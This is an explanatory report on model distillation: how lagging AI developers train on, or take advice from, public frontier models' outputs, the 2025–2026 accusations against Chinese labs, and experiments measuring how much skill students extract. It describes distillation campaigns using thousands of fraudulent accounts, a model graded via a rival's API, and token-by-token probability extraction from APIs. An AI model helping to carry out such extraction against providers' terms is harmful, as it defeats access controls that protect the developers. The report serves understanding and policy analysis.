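# How far public AI models let laggards catch up through distillation and advice

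## What a public model gives away and what stays private

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, sell access to their artificial intelligence models. A customer sends a request through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs use the model) and keeps the answer. Some of these customers build competing models. They can train their own model on the answers, which is called distillation. They can also use the public model as a research assistant that writes code, plans experiments and finds bugs, which this report calls advice. How long can the maker of a strong model stay ahead if everyone can use it in these ways?

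The leader is the developer with the most capable models, and a laggard is a developer trying to reach that level from behind. The public baseline is the capability that anyone can get from models on open sale or free to download. Whatever the leader has beyond that baseline is its private lead, which includes any model it has built and not released. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described frontier companies as relying more and more on their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their own work. (Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.)

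When a leader puts its best model on sale, that model becomes the public baseline. The leader's private lead shrinks to whatever it still keeps back, along with its know-how and its compute, meaning the chips and chip-hours it can spend on training, experiments and serving users. A laggard can rent the new capability the same day, but it still lacks its own model at that level that it can modify, sell and run on its own machines. Building one takes data, chips and time, and the dispute is over how much of these a laggard can save by using the leader's answers.

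A paying customer gets little besides the model's text. The API does not provide the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, probably several terabytes for today's leading models), its training data, or the sequence of steps that produced it. Many developers also hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Anthropic considers these traces the most valuable data a distiller can get, according to its statement in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

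### How developers build a model, and where a rival's answers can enter

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest run. Developers feed a model trillions of words, mostly from the internet, and adjust it until it predicts each next piece of text well. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but tends to continue a user's text instead of replying to it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the base model on requests paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a check scores each attempt (for instance, a program runs the code or compares a sum with the right answer), and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers call everything after pretraining "post-training".

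Real pipelines repeat some of these steps. The Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.AI) published GLM-5 in February 2026. According to a summary by Nathan Lambert, a US researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, Zhipu applied supervised fine-tuning to a base model and then ran three rounds of reinforcement learning. One round was for reasoning, one for agentic work (long tasks in which the model uses tools) and one for general behaviour.

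A rival's answers are more useful for some of these stages than for others. They are a poor substitute for pretraining text, if only because there are too few of them. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert puts the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 at 20 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is under one percent of a pretraining corpus of several trillion words.

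A stronger model's answers are most useful to a laggard for supervised fine-tuning. The laggard collects a set of requests, sends them to the stronger model, throws out the bad responses and trains on the rest. These datasets have grown quickly. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, an online course from RLHF Book, gives approximate sizes of 10 million tokens for Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 and 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3 in 2025. Much of the everyday use is more mundane than copying, since developers use many of the tokens they buy to have a strong model clean up and rewrite data they already own.

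A good set of answers also doesn't guarantee a good student model. Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make the student worse for no obvious reason. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today*, fine-tuning on a first set of answers starts a long process, and a developer still has to generate and filter more data and then refine the model with extensive reinforcement learning before it performs like the best Chinese models of 2026.

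Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of training to copy because it corrects the model's own behaviour. Another model's attempts help little, since the student would seldom have produced them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written from inside the AI developer Zyphra, makes this its central argument. According to the paper, distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for fine-tuning and for "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. This is a practitioner's judgement without measurements to support it, though it comes from a company that says it distills too. Lambert's point about compute supports the same conclusion, since generating attempts uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning and a laggard has to generate them with its own model.

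A rival's model can still help train a student model by grading its attempts or writing its tasks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used Claude as the scorer for reinforcement learning by having it grade responses against a rubric. Anthropic also lists generating tens of thousands of distinct tasks as an aim of such campaigns. Lambert doubts that the rubric work was used in a live training run, because the requests came from too many scattered accounts.

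The venture firm Sequoia Capital puts more weight on the early help. It sees post-training as expensive discovery and thinks a stronger teacher model lets a laggard replace part of it with cheaper learning. The two views are partly compatible. Training on a rival's answers gives a laggard a better start if it already has the systems for reinforcement learning, but a laggard without them gets a model that imitates well and then stops improving.

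### Distillation, advice and other ways that knowledge leaks

The word "distillation" has a narrow technical sense and a loose everyday one. In the technical sense, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learns to match the teacher's full spread of probabilities. Gizmodo's *What Is AI Model Distillation?* gives the example of a teacher that assigns a picture an 85 percent chance of being a motorcycle and a 12 percent chance of being an e-bike. Those odds carry more information than the label "motorcycle" alone. Lambert points out that a rival cannot do this through a commercial API, which does not expose the necessary probabilities. When people say that one company distills from another, they mean it in the loose sense of training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one.

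Companies routinely distill their own models. Google distills its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the senators, and Anthropic says frontier developers in general do the same. Academics also distill commercial models, mostly without objection. The dispute is over unauthorized distillation, which breaks the provider's terms of service or access rules.

A public model can also help a lagging company through advice, without any of its answers entering a training set. An engineer can ask it to write a script, explain why a training run failed or suggest an experiment, which speeds up the company's own research. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes how the Shanghai developer MiniMax, which the three US agencies accuse of distillation,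 also used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to generate, analyse and refine code for its internal software.

A leading company can counter distillation more easily than it can stop rivals from getting advice from its model. Anthropic recognises distillation by patterns such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, but a rival's request for help with a bug looks like any other customer's. Hiding the reasoning trace takes away good training data but does little harm to somebody who only wants working code. The leader also gets advice, from better models and sooner. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, treats this as a wildcard. It describes the present gains as noticeable but modest, and suggests that in a few years they could widen the gap between companies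 even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

Laggards can also catch up without using a public model. They can steal the weights, which gives them the whole model at once, whereas distillation, in Toner's words, "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale". They can steal algorithmic secrets, which are private know-how that often fits in a few sentences, or get them from researchers who change jobs. They can also read what leaders publish, or learn from a release that something is possible. Epoch AI gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several developers brought out reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

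A laggard that releases a reasoning model soon after the leader may have trained on the leader's answers, worked out the method from public hints, hired somebody who knew it, or done some of each. Outsiders see the same shrinking gap in each case, so they can't use it alone to measure distillation.

### Catching up and overtaking

Epoch AI lists three options for a developer short of compute. It can develop better algorithms and data than its richer rivals, replicate their innovations, or use their models, for example to generate training data. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them, while the other two mainly help it catch up. Those two may still help it overtake later, because a developer close behind has a smaller gap to close when it finds something new or gets more chips.

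Epoch AI also considers whether each option helps the poorer side more than the richer one. If both sides gain equally from an option, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Distillation favors the poorer side more than the alternatives do, because only the laggard has a stronger model to learn from.

Timing limits how far distillation can help a laggard catch up. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April. A laggard then spends a month collecting answers and three months training, which is Epoch AI's round figure for a run. It finishes its own model in August, seven months after the leader. Better distillation can shorten the four months after release but not the three before it. Timing also limits which models a student could have learned from, and people disagree about particular cases. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came too late to influence Kimi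 K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while the three US agencies say that Moonshot used significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

A distilled model can sometimes outscore the model it learned from on commonly used tests. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Opus, and attributes much of this to careful internal distillation from Opus. For that reason, he doesn't rule out a Chinese model passing the US frontier, though he calls it unlikely. But a laggard that beats the public model it learned from may still trail a stronger model that the leader hasn't released. Lambert notes that frontier companies keep internal models specifically to generate training data.

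Anyone can run public tests on released models to see whether a gap is closing. Finding out whether a laggard has overtaken the leader also requires testing models that outsiders cannot reach. Officials who accuse Chinese companies of copying tend to claim only that the gap is closing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the copies do not replicate the full capabilities of US models, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports. The acting head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spoke of campaigns that "threaten to close the gap".

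### The dispute since 2025

The argument became prominent in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that approached the frontier on some key benchmarks. It was rumoured to have cost a fraction of what the large US companies spend. OpenAI soon accused DeepSeek of distilling the model behind ChatGPT, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" for this. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers had noticed people with alleged ties to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024.

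In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks. Google cited one attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic cited over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Kratsios's memo followed on 23 April, and in June Anthropic also accused Alibaba. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* dates the three US agencies' advisory against six Chinese companies to 8 September. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, claims that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent, based on the company's own early evidence. Ahead of a Pacific summit in mid-November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that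 distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*).

The US agencies hold that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. Epoch AI holds that distillation helps but compute is the deciding factor. Its writer's weak guess, from evidence he calls patchy, is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor.

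The remaining camp thinks bans mostly protect incumbents. Lambert, in Interconnects, wants Anthropic to guard its intellectual property without asking the government to entrench its position. Sequoia Capital, which has a stake in the issue as an investor, complains that a Western developer may lawfully learn from a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) but not from the outputs of GPT or Claude. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asks policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions.

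## Experiments that train one model on another's answers

Developers seldom disclose which rival outputs they trained on, so outsiders argue about copying based on indirect signs. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a teacher model and a student model themselves, training the student on the teacher's answers, and measuring what the student can do afterwards. Students have gained anywhere from almost nothing to nearly all of the teacher's abilities, largely depending on what they receive from the teacher.

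### Three ways to learn from a teacher

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the context (the request plus the text so far). Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, produces 151,936 probabilities per step, one for each token in its vocabulary. Here $p_T(v \mid c)$ is the probability that the teacher gives token $v$ in context $c$, and $p_S(v \mid c)$ is the student's.

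The first method is distillation in the narrow technical sense, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities. At each step $t$ the trainer computes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid c_t)}{p_S(v \mid c_t)}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is $0.8\log 1.6 + 0.2\log 0.4$, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum of the divergences over all steps. This sum is zero when the two models give the same probabilities at every step.

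The second method, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers, raises the probability of each token $y_t$ that the teacher wrote. The quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

This looks cruder, but with enough answers it aims at the same target. A teacher that gives a token probability 0.8 writes it about 80 percent of the time, so the frequencies in its answers carry the probabilities. The average loss at one step works out as

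$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_T}\left[-\log p_S(v \mid c)\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) + H(p_T)$$

where $H(p_T)$, the teacher's entropy, measures how unpredictable the teacher is. Nothing the student does can change that term, so lowering the loss lowers the same divergence as before. The difference is that the student needs many more examples to see the odds that the first method gives it directly.

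Both methods train the student on text the teacher would write. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from Thinking Machines Lab, a US company that offers a model-training service, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but a novice rarely reaches the grandmaster's positions. A student that makes an early mistake the teacher never makes has not been trained to continue from there, and errors accumulate over long answers.

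On-policy distillation, the third method, has the student write the text. The student attempts a task, and the teacher reads the attempt and reports how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student chose. The trainer turns this into a score for every token. In the version that *DIAL-OPD* (2026) gives, the score $r_t$ and the direction $g$ in which training moves the student's weights $\theta$ are

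$$r_t = \log p_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\left[\sum_t r_t \,\nabla_\theta \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

In the two-token example, the token the teacher rates at 0.2 gets a score of $\log 0.4$, about −0.92, so training makes the student pick it less often. The other token scores $\log 1.6$, about +0.47, and becomes more common. The negative of the score, averaged over the student's own choices, is the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)$, which swaps the two models. Minimising it pushes the student to settle on one behaviour the teacher favours instead of spreading its probability across several poor ones.

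The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is that the student gets more feedback. A check on the final answer gives one score for a whole attempt, while a teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a model with 4 billion parameters, treated it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher, with 235 billion, penalised the tokens that began each mistake in the reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed from everything before it.

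### What a customer of a closed model can use

The first and third methods require the teacher's probabilities. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that APIs widely offered token probabilities early on, and that many providers have since restricted them because of what outsiders could extract. APIs that still return them typically do so for only the 5 or 20 most likely tokens at each step.

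On-policy distillation requires something even less common, a teacher that can score text written by another model. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of post-training software, the teacher scores the student's tokens one by one, so both models must split text into tokens in the same way, which models from different families usually don't. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) presents a method for models with mismatched tokenizers, but the method still computes the teacher's probabilities. It therefore helps someone learning from an open-weight model of another family, but not a customer of a closed one.

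Developers distilling a closed model therefore have to use its written answers, and providers don't release all of the text. Libon and colleagues note that OpenAI returns only summaries of the reasoning behind its o-series answers, and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. A customer can also ask a closed model to grade a student model's attempt in words, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did, but a grade for the whole attempt is much less detailed than a score for every token.

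Developers mainly use on-policy distillation with their own models. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article by the US model-sharing company Hugging Face, reports that most leading open-weight developers adopted the same method this year. They use reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics or code, and then distill all the experts into one student. DeepSeek-V4 works this way, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses more than ten such teachers. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and trained from the same base model. After three rounds of reinforcement learning on GLM-5, Zhipu distills from an earlier version of the model to recover abilities that the later rounds weakened. When a technical report credits "distillation" for a gain, the developer may therefore not have used a rival's model.

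### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

The first wave of copies came in early 2023, when several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that they had nearly caught up. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They didn't need the API, because users had already posted many conversations online. The team collected about 50,000 dialogues from the site ShareGPT, some 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 examples from Discord servers. They then trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

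About 70 crowd workers compared answers to 255 requests without knowing which model had written which, and they rated roughly 70 percent of the imitation's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitations trained on these conversations improved on none of the team's benchmarks, which covered factual questions, general knowledge and programming, and adding data didn't help. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

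The models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA answered with a list in 13 percent of the cases where ChatGPT did. This rose to 50 percent after training on 20 million tokens and 81 percent after 150 million, close to the 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident tone even faster. In one example from the paper, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explain a point about reinforcement learning with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but all of the imitation model's claims are wrong.

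Copying ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. The team had ChatGPT generate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on those alone raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. Gudibande and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and fine-tuning teaches it to bring that knowledge out. A fine-tuning set about a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data could not close the gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT, but using a larger base model raised scores steadily.

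The team cautioned that its result came from simple data collection methods and only supervised fine-tuning, and that ChatGPT might have seen some test questions in training. It also concluded that if two developers have equally good base models, one can easily reproduce the behaviour of the other's model, and this has held up well. In 2023 the copiers' base models were far behind, but by 2025 the best open ones were much closer.

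### What reasoning traces changed

A reasoning trace shows a student model how to reach an answer, including false starts and corrections, whereas ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly went straight to the result. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of R1's reasoning ability other models could learn from its text. They fine-tuned open-weight Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1 for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that such a distillation needs around 4 billion tokens, more than 25 times the largest set in the Berkeley experiment.

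The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt, according to Guo and colleagues. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition for US high-school students, MATH is a set of somewhat easier competition problems, and GPQA consists of doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
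| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

The smallest student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could fit on a phone, solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. The comparison was somewhat unequal because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not reasoning models, but nobody in 2023 had achieved anything like this through imitation. On GPQA, the same student scored 16 points below GPT-4o, on a test where random guessing among four options would score 25%. No Qwen student matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA. Competition mathematics requires patient working from a modest stock of facts, and the traces taught that kind of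 working. Science questions also require knowledge, which a small model has less room to store.

Smaller students score lower on every test, which supports the same reading. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. The largest Qwen student does nearly as much calculation per token as its teacher, R1, because it has 32 billion parameters and R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion for each token.

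The amount of data the transfer needs depends on what the student can already do. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a capable Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, selected for difficulty, variety and quality. Gemini wrote the original traces, and a later version, s1.1, used traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The team also controlled how long the model reasoned. If it reasoned for too long, the program cut it off and made it answer. If it tried to stop early, the program added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and the model often caught its own mistakes. Lengthening the reasoning raised s1's score on AIME from 50 to 57 percent. On competition mathematics, s1 beat o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, by up to 27 percent.

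A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same s1 model, concludes that the pretrained weights already held the ability to reason and the examples only brought it out. This is close to what Gudibande and colleagues thought fine-tuning does. It also suggests that imitation looked weak in 2023 and strong in 2025 because the later traces were better training material and the later base models had more ability to bring out.

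Larger gains still take a lot of data. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) developed recipes for reasoning datasets. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts from the third OpenThoughts dataset, with answers from Alibaba's open reasoning model QwQ-32B, and reached 60 percent on AIME. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, each further gain required multiplying the data. The company estimates that going from 60 to 70 percent this way would take about 2 million prompts. DeepSeek distilled a newer version of R1 into a Qwen3 model of the same size, using an undisclosed number of prompts, and reached 86 percent. The 7-billion-parameter student in the table, built on an older Qwen model, scored 55.5 percent.

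### The same skill through three kinds of access

The experiments above changed the student, the teacher and the data all at once. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, held the models fixed and changed what the student could see. They made the teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, which raised its score from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. The student was the original Qwen3-0.6B, so the two differed only in the skill that the teacher's "owner" had added privately.

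The team called its measure private value recovery. If $U(B)$, $U(T)$ and $U(S)$ are the scores of the base model, the teacher and the trained student, the share of the private skill that the student recovers is

$$\mathrm{PVR} = \frac{U(S) - U(B)}{U(T) - U(B)}$$

Recovery is the share of the gap between the student's starting score and the teacher's score that training closes. On GSM8K, the student started at 4.0 percent and the teacher scored 44.6 percent. When trained on only the teacher's top probabilities, the student scored 8.8 percent, a recovery of about 12 percent. When trained on all the probabilities, the student scored 26.9 percent, a recovery of 56 percent. When trained on 2,000 answers that the teacher had written, with their working, the student scored 43.0 percent, a recovery of 96 percent. Each figure is an average over three runs.

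The written answers helped the student more than the full probabilities did, even though the probabilities carry more information per token, because the team collected the probabilities only on the text of the questions. The student learned to match the teacher's predictions there and never saw its probabilities along a solution. The written answers contained the solutions step by step, and for this kind of mathematics those steps were what the student needed to learn. Someone who could obtain full probabilities along the teacher's own answers would get both the solutions and the teacher's predictions at each step. Nie and colleagues point out that a customer can do this one token at a time by asking for the next token, appending it and asking again. When they trained the student on written answers and probabilities together, it recovered 102.6 percent, which is statistically the same as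 all of it.

The gap between 12 and 56 percent comes from the tokens that a limited API leaves out. Nie and colleagues derived how much uncertainty this creates at a single step. Let the API show raw scores for the $K$ likeliest tokens out of a vocabulary of $V$. Each hidden token can score at most $\tau$, the lowest score on show. If $Z_A$ is the sum of the exponentials of the visible scores, the hidden tokens can hold at most the following share of the probability:

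$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{Z_A + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

With 20 tokens visible, this bound averages 0.91, so in the worst case nearly everything remains unknown. The bound is loose, though, because the hidden tokens actually held an average of 0.18 of the probability. An API that returns true probabilities reveals that share, but even with this access the students recovered only 12 percent.

The student trained on the teacher's top probabilities recovered 12 percent, but a control student trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no teacher, recovered 8 percent. The spread between runs of the first student was about 3 points. On this task, the top probabilities helped the student very little.

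How closely a student resembled its teacher was a poor guide to whether it had the teacher's skills. The student trained on full probabilities closed 99 percent of the distance to the teacher, measured by KL divergence on general text, but still missed almost half of the mathematics. The ranking of the methods also changed with a different skill. When the team repeated the experiment with a teacher fine-tuned for programming, training on the top probabilities recovered 46 percent of the skill, full probabilities 44 percent, and written answers all of it. Written answers worked best both times, and every customer gets them.

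The result is more limited than the figures in the title suggest. Student and teacher shared a base model, which Nie and colleagues treat as close to a best case for copying. In a separate trial with a teacher about three times the student's size, training on limited probabilities from the teacher brought the student no closer to it than training without a teacher, and the team did not measure how much skill transferred. The teacher also acquired its skill from a few thousand publicly available school problems, which makes it very different from a frontier model with years of private post-training.

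### R1-Zero and reasoning without a teacher

A distilled student that reasons well doesn't prove that it needed a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, to find out how far reinforcement learning goes without any worked examples. The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that had never gone through supervised fine-tuning, and gave it questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and science. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ for a correct result and for keeping its reasoning and its result in separate marked sections. The trainer then compared each answer with the other 15:

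$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training made answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Over 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, the model made more than five million attempts, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check and revise its work, though it was given no worked examples of how to do this. After about step 8,000, the word "wait" suddenly appeared far more often. The finished R1, whose training added some supervised examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning, scored 79.8 percent, so the model reached nearly the same score without these additions.

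Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, because the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers those models had written. They say they did not add such text on purpose. To test whether this explained the gains, they ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1, so its data could not have included a reasoning model's traces. It reached 22.3 percent on AIME, against 7.9 percent for the ordinary chat version of that model. This rules out copied traces as the source of the gain, though its data could still have included earlier ChatGPT text. This account comes from DeepSeek itself.

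After R1-Zero, a rival's speed in building a reasoning model is weaker evidence that it copied one. A laggard with a strong base model, a good supply of checkable questions and enough compute can use reinforcement learning without a teacher. The same paper also shows why a laggard might prefer to copy. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model reached 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a student of the same size trained on R1's answers reached 72.6 and 62.1. DeepSeek's early attempts at pure reinforcement learning on its own 7- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no useful gain on AIME, because the models fell into repetition as their answers grew longer. Small models seem to gain most from a teacher because they have trouble finding good solutions on their own.

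### On-policy distillation against reinforcement learning

Alibaba's Qwen team ran the most cited comparison of training compute. It took a small Qwen3 model that had already trained on a teacher's written answers and scored 55.0 percent on AIME, then trained it further in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 percent in 1,800. On GPQA, the model scored 61.3 percent after reinforcement learning and 63.3 percent after on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab, which reproduces these figures from the Qwen3 technical report, then tried on-policy distillation itself. It started with the student that had reached 60 percent with OpenThoughts data and raised its score to 70 percent in about 150 steps, using some 77,000 prompts.

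The company estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than reaching 70 percent by supervised distillation would have. On-policy distillation used about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, counting both models. Training the student on 2 million ready-made answers would have taken $1.5 \times 10^{21}$, nine times as many, or about thirty times as many if the teacher had to write those answers first. But the company extrapolated the 2 million figure from a smaller run, and it put reinforcement learning at roughly the same compute on "reasonable assumptions". The saving is therefore an estimate from a firm that provides the tools for this kind of training, while the tenfold saving in the Qwen report at least compares two runs that Alibaba carried out.

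The saving covers only the last stage of training and leaves out the cost of giving the teacher its skill, usually through the reinforcement learning that the student then avoids. A developer can't use this method to go beyond the best teacher it has. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of related methods, lists the need for a much stronger teacher as its first limitation and instability when the student is too weak to follow the teacher as its second. The method also adjusts only choices that the student already makes at least occasionally, so Thinking Machines Lab first trains the student on written answers to widen the range of choices it makes.

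A laggard mostly can't get these savings from a closed leader, because the teacher would have to return token probabilities for the student's text. It can get them from an open-weight teacher. The leader gets them in full, since it can use its strongest model this way to train every smaller model it makes. The laggard can still buy the closed model's written answers, which may transfer most of the skill, but it has to buy many more of them.

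### Narrow tests, small students and open teachers

Nearly every score in these experiments comes from short problems with one correct answer, which are easy to grade automatically and favour the kind of ability that reasoning traces teach best. Customers want models that can carry out long jobs in large codebases, use tools and recover from surprises. Even R1 improved little at such work. It scored 49.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, against 42.0 for the DeepSeek-V3 model without reasoning training. Its developers explained that they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. The students trained on R1's answers inherited the same emphasis. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and that OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse on tasks that depend on remembering facts. Guo and colleagues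 also worried that versions of test questions had reached the training data, which can inflate scores, so they tried R1 on the 2025 AIME. It solved 75 percent of the problems, slightly fewer than on the 2024 exam.

The students are also small, at 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while a Chinese developer trying to match the US frontier trains a model at least as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. A larger student might absorb more from the same answers because it has more room for knowledge, but it might also have less left to gain because it has learned more in pretraining. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger, and a university can't easily run the test at that size. The R1 students also stopped after supervised fine-tuning, whereas a company would go on to long reinforcement learning, during which part of the lead from distillation might disappear.

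Finally, most of the teachers were open. R1, QwQ and Qwen3 show their complete reasoning to anyone, which makes them convenient for research but unlike the models that laggards most want to copy. The Berkeley team used a closed teacher, but it wrote no reasoning traces, and the team's results are more than three years old. The s1 team used Gemini's traces for a thousand examples. None of these experiments trained a student on the summarised reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic return today, which is what a rival copying from those companies has to work with.

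## What copying saves and what a laggard must still pay for

The experiments above measure how much skill a student model can take from a teacher, but not how much compute this saves a company whose rival has ten times as many chips. Anson Ho estimated the saving in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu together, and OpenAI spent even more. Ho asked whether the poorer companies could use their chips efficiently enough to make up the difference.

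### Shortcuts that both sides can take

Ho's condition is that a shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps the compute-poor much more than the compute-rich. This is easiest to see with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. Let $G$ be the leader's effective compute divided by the laggard's. If a shortcut multiplies the leader's effective compute by $m_L$ and the laggard's by $m_P$, the new gap is

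$$G' = G \cdot \frac{m_L}{m_P}$$

If a shortcut triples the laggard's effective compute and does nothing for the leader, a ten-fold gap shrinks to about 3.3.

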